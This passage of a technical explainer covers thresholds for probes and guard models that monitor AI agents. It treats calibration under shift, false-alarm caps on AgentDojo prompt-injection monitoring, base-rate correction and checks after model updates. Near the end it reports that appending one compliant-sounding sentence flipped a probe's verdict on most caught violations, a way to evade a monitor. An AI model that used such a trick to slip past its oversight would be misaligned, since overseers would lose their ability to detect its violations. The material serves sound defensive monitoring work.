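| Whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction in a tool's output (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0% | 18.7% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

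The false-alarm caps held in two settings but failed on AgentDojo, where the probe's 10% threshold raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). A text-based monitor and a monitor that combined both kinds of score each raised 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test negatives had come from the same population, 14 or more false alarms would have occurred in fewer than 1 in 500 audits. The two sets came from the same benchmark and agent but differed in the users' tasks.

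In the last setting, the procedure had only 23 negatives, too few to set a threshold for either cap, so it raised no alarms. The paper rightly does not count this as a false positive rate of zero.

### Repair with a few labelled examples

The most dependable fix is to label some of the new data and set the threshold again. This assumes that the probe still ranks the new examples well and that the labelled examples are a fair sample of each class.

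Sadhu and colleagues tried this with guard models, separate classifiers trained to screen text for harmful content. Qwen3Guard ranked the cases well but caught only about 8% of the regulatory violations at its own threshold. The table shows F1 at each detector's own threshold and at thresholds re-chosen with labelled cases from the same domain.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at its own threshold | F1 after ten labelled pairs | F1 with all the labels |
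|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhu and colleagues' probe | 0.952 | 0.897 | 0.871 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| General language model as judge | 0.901 | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 |
| WildGuard | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 |

Resetting the threshold on ten pairs recovered most of the lost performance for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. The two weakest detectors also improved, but their new F1 scores are still below 0.67, the score a detector gets on balanced data by calling every case a violation. The judge and the probe got worse because their thresholds were already good and ten pairs gave noisier ones.

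For balanced accuracy, a new midpoint threshold does better on average than the old threshold only if the old one is off by more than the midpoint's standard error. That standard error is 0.22 standard deviations in the two-normal model with ten examples per class, as calculated earlier. You can't observe the old threshold's error directly, and the measured difference between the two thresholds includes the new one's sampling error. A reasonable rule is therefore to switch only if they differ by more than √2 × 0.22, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

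Ten pairs are too few to set a threshold that caps false positives, which requires the much larger numbers of negatives given earlier. Finding ten positives can also take a lot of labeling. If 1% of examples are positive, it takes about 1,000 labels on a random sample.

Evidence on probabilities also supports this, though it doesn't test thresholds directly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models that judge whether an answer is correct and give a confidence between 0 and 1. They fitted a recalibration of these confidences in one domain, such as mathematics or summarization, and applied it in another. Platt scaling fitted on the old domain did harm in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, did harm in 9% when they fitted it on 16 labels from the new domain.

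The comparison changes both the method and the source of the labels, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement. Temperature scaling also can't correct an offset. It divides the logit by a constant, and a probability of 0.5 has a logit of zero, which stays zero, so no decision at the default threshold changes. Moving the threshold would require using the 16 labels to fit an added constant.

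### One threshold per domain

When a classifier serves several known domains, each can have its own threshold. Sadhu and colleagues recommend this because their probe's direction transferred between regulatory domains better than its threshold did. Separate thresholds require labelled data from every domain and a reliable way to tell which domain a new example belongs to. If the classifier has to guess the domain, a wrong guess applies the wrong threshold and can lead to a wrong decision. Domains with few labels can keep the shared threshold until there is good evidence against it.

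Nobody can set a separate threshold for a domain that doesn't exist yet, but the available datasets can show how badly a shared threshold may do. This involves fitting the probe and choosing the threshold on all but one dataset, measuring TPR and FPR on the one left out, and repeating for each dataset. The spread of the results matters as much as the average. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (Opitz, 2024) made a similar proposal earlier, to calibrate on other datasets and report the expected accuracy.

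### Correcting for a new base rate

Sometimes the only change is that positives have become rarer or more common. If the scores are calibrated logits, the correction is to add the change in the log-odds of the base rate:

new logit = old logit + log(π_new/(1 − π_new)) − log(π_old/(1 − π_old))

Suppose the base rate was 50% in the validation data and is 10% in use. The correction adds log(1/9) ≈ −2.2 to each logit, so an example that had a probability of 0.9 now has a probability of 0.5. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 on the corrected probabilities is the same as raising it from 0 to 2.2 on the old logits.

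This correction assumes that the scores within each class have the same distribution as before and that the old logits were calibrated. Probe scores and Yes/No margins often aren't calibrated. If an overconfident probe's logits are all twice as large as they should be, the right threshold on its scale is 4.4, and a correction of 2.2 moves the threshold only half as far as it should.

The correction also applies only to criteria that depend on the base rate, such as accuracy or expected cost. It would worsen a threshold chosen for balanced accuracy or for a cap on the false positive rate.

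The new base rate may itself be unknown. One way to estimate it from unlabelled data starts from the share of examples above some threshold, r = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR. Solving for the base rate gives

π = (r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

In the two-normal model, a threshold of 1 has a TPR of 0.841 and an FPR of 0.159. If 22.7% of the new scores are above 1, the estimated share of positives in the new data is (0.227 − 0.159)/(0.841 − 0.159), or 10%.

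Afrin and Shihab include an iterative version of this idea in their comparison. It starts from the old base rate, corrects every probability with the log-odds formula, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats until the base rate barely changes. They had only 16 unlabelled scores per new domain. Even with labels, an estimate from 16 examples would have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points when the base rate is near one half.

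A bigger danger is that the scores have shifted as well. Suppose the base rate is 10% in both datasets and the threshold that maximizes accuracy on the validation data is 2.10, but all the new scores are half a standard deviation higher. Then 37.1% of the new scores lie above 1, and the formula estimates a base rate of 31%. The correction lowers the threshold to 1.40, although the most accurate threshold for the new data is 2.60. This reduces accuracy from 91.6% at the uncorrected threshold to 82.1%.

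More unlabelled data can't remove this risk. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without some assumption about how labels relate to scores, no method can guarantee calibration on a new domain from old labelled data and new unlabelled data. The same limit applies to thresholds. Two new datasets can have identical scores but need different thresholds, for example if the top-scoring half of examples are positive in one and only the top tenth are positive in the other. The correction in the pneumonia benchmark therefore needed an assumed share of ill patients.

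### Centring on the median

If you subtract the median of the unlabelled scores from every score and use zero as the threshold, you label half of the examples positive, whatever the base rate. This worked for Villuri and colleagues' logic questions, where half of the right answers were YES.

With 10% positives in the two-normal model, the median of all scores is 0.13, far below the midpoint of 1. Centring the scores on their median labels 500 of 1,000 examples positive, 97 correctly and 403 incorrectly. Accuracy is 59.4%, compared with 84.1% when the threshold is at the midpoint.

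If you know that the base rate is 10%, you can label the highest-scoring 10% of examples positive instead. That puts the threshold at about 1.7, with a TPR of 61% and an FPR of 4.3%. It also makes the number of false positives equal the number of false negatives, which may not be the criterion you want. To reproduce the midpoint threshold, you would have to label the top 22.7% positive.

A safer way to use the median is to shift the validation threshold by the difference between the new median and the validation median. This works if the base rate, whatever it is, is the same in both datasets and all the scores moved by the same amount. It fails when the validation data are balanced and the new data aren't, because the median then drops from 1 to 0.13, and the threshold drops with it, even though the scores within each class haven't moved.

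### Declining to decide

You can also have a person review uncertain cases. Suppose scores are measured in standard deviations and the validation threshold is 1, but the scores may have shifted by up to 0.5 in either direction. You can call examples above 1.5 positive and examples below 0.5 negative, and send the rest for review.

On balanced data from the two-normal model, this review band sends 24% of the examples to reviewers. The classifier gets 91% of the rest right if the scores haven't shifted, and 88% if they have all risen by half a standard deviation. A single threshold would get 81% of all examples right after the same rise. The method assumes that reviewers have time for the hard cases and do better on them than the classifier. It protects only against shifts up to about the width of the band, since a rise of two standard deviations would still put most negatives above 1.5, the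 top of the band.

Sometimes it is best not to use a threshold, as in the web-agent setting with 23 negatives. The scores can still rank cases for review. A report should include the share of cases the classifier decided, because a classifier that decides only easy cases can look very accurate.

### Monitoring a threshold in use

The easiest things to monitor are the share of examples above the threshold and the median and upper percentiles of the scores, because none of them requires labels. If 22.7% of the validation scores were above the threshold, the share among 1,000 new independent scores should be within about 2.6 points of that, 95% of the time. A larger change means that something is different, but as the base-rate example showed, a jump to 37% can come from more positives or from higher scores. These two causes call for opposite remedies, so labels are needed to tell which one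 occurred.

Reviewing only the alarms shows how many are false, but not how many positives the classifier missed. Estimating the misses also requires reviewing a random sample of the examples below the threshold. If positives are rare, it is more efficient to sample more heavily just below the threshold and then weight each example by one over its chance of selection.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* provides a test that accounts for uncertainty in a threshold set to cap false positives. Suppose the threshold is the r-th highest score among m calibration negatives. If the new negatives come from the same distribution, the number of alarms among n of them follows a beta-binomial distribution with parameters n, r and m − r + 1, and its mean is nr/(m + 1). On AgentDojo, with r = 5, m = 100 and n = 75, the expected number of alarms was 3.7, but the probe raised 14. A binomial test with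 a fixed rate would warn too often because it treats the threshold as exact.

Repeated checks also produce false warnings. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false warning in a year. Testing at the 0.1% level reduces the chance to about 5%, but small changes then take longer to detect.

Measuring the change in the base rate is a poor substitute for these checks. Afrin and Shihab examined whether the difference in the share of correct answers between two domains predicts how badly a recalibration will transfer. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when another model had written the answers. They also built a statistical test that uses this difference to detect failed recalibrations. Even with 1,024 labels, its power was only 0.13, so it would miss most failures.

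### After a model or prompt update

A new model version, a fine-tune, a different system prompt or a change in numerical precision can move every score at once, so it is best to check the threshold before the change goes into use. Bhatt and Ivanova's correction for answer bias, described earlier, seldom kept most of its benefit on another model or prompt format.

The check runs a fixed set of labelled examples that represent current use through the old and new versions, then compares AUROC, the two class means, and TPR and FPR at the old threshold. Most of the sampling noise cancels because the same examples go through both versions. If AUROC is about the same but the class means have shifted in the same direction, the probe needs a new threshold. If AUROC has dropped, the probe needs retraining before a new threshold is chosen.

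Retraining a probe may need only a few labelled examples. Sadhu and colleagues refitted their probe with ten labelled pairs on four fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUROC stayed within 0.006 of the original model's 0.962. They refitted the direction each time and used separate validation data to choose the layer and threshold, so this doesn't show that the old probe or the old threshold would have worked after fine-tuning.

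Small changes to a prompt can affect a probe more than large ones. Sadhu and colleagues found that rewording the instruction or using a different template left the AUROC at about 0.95. Moving the rule to the end of the text, after the case, lowered it to 0.668, because the probe reads the activations at the last token. Appending one sentence in the tone of a compliant report reversed the verdict on 72% of the violations that the probe had caught. A probe that reads the last token should therefore be checked again after any edit to the end of the prompt.

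A new threshold also needs its own test, on labelled examples that played no part in revealing the problem or setting the threshold.
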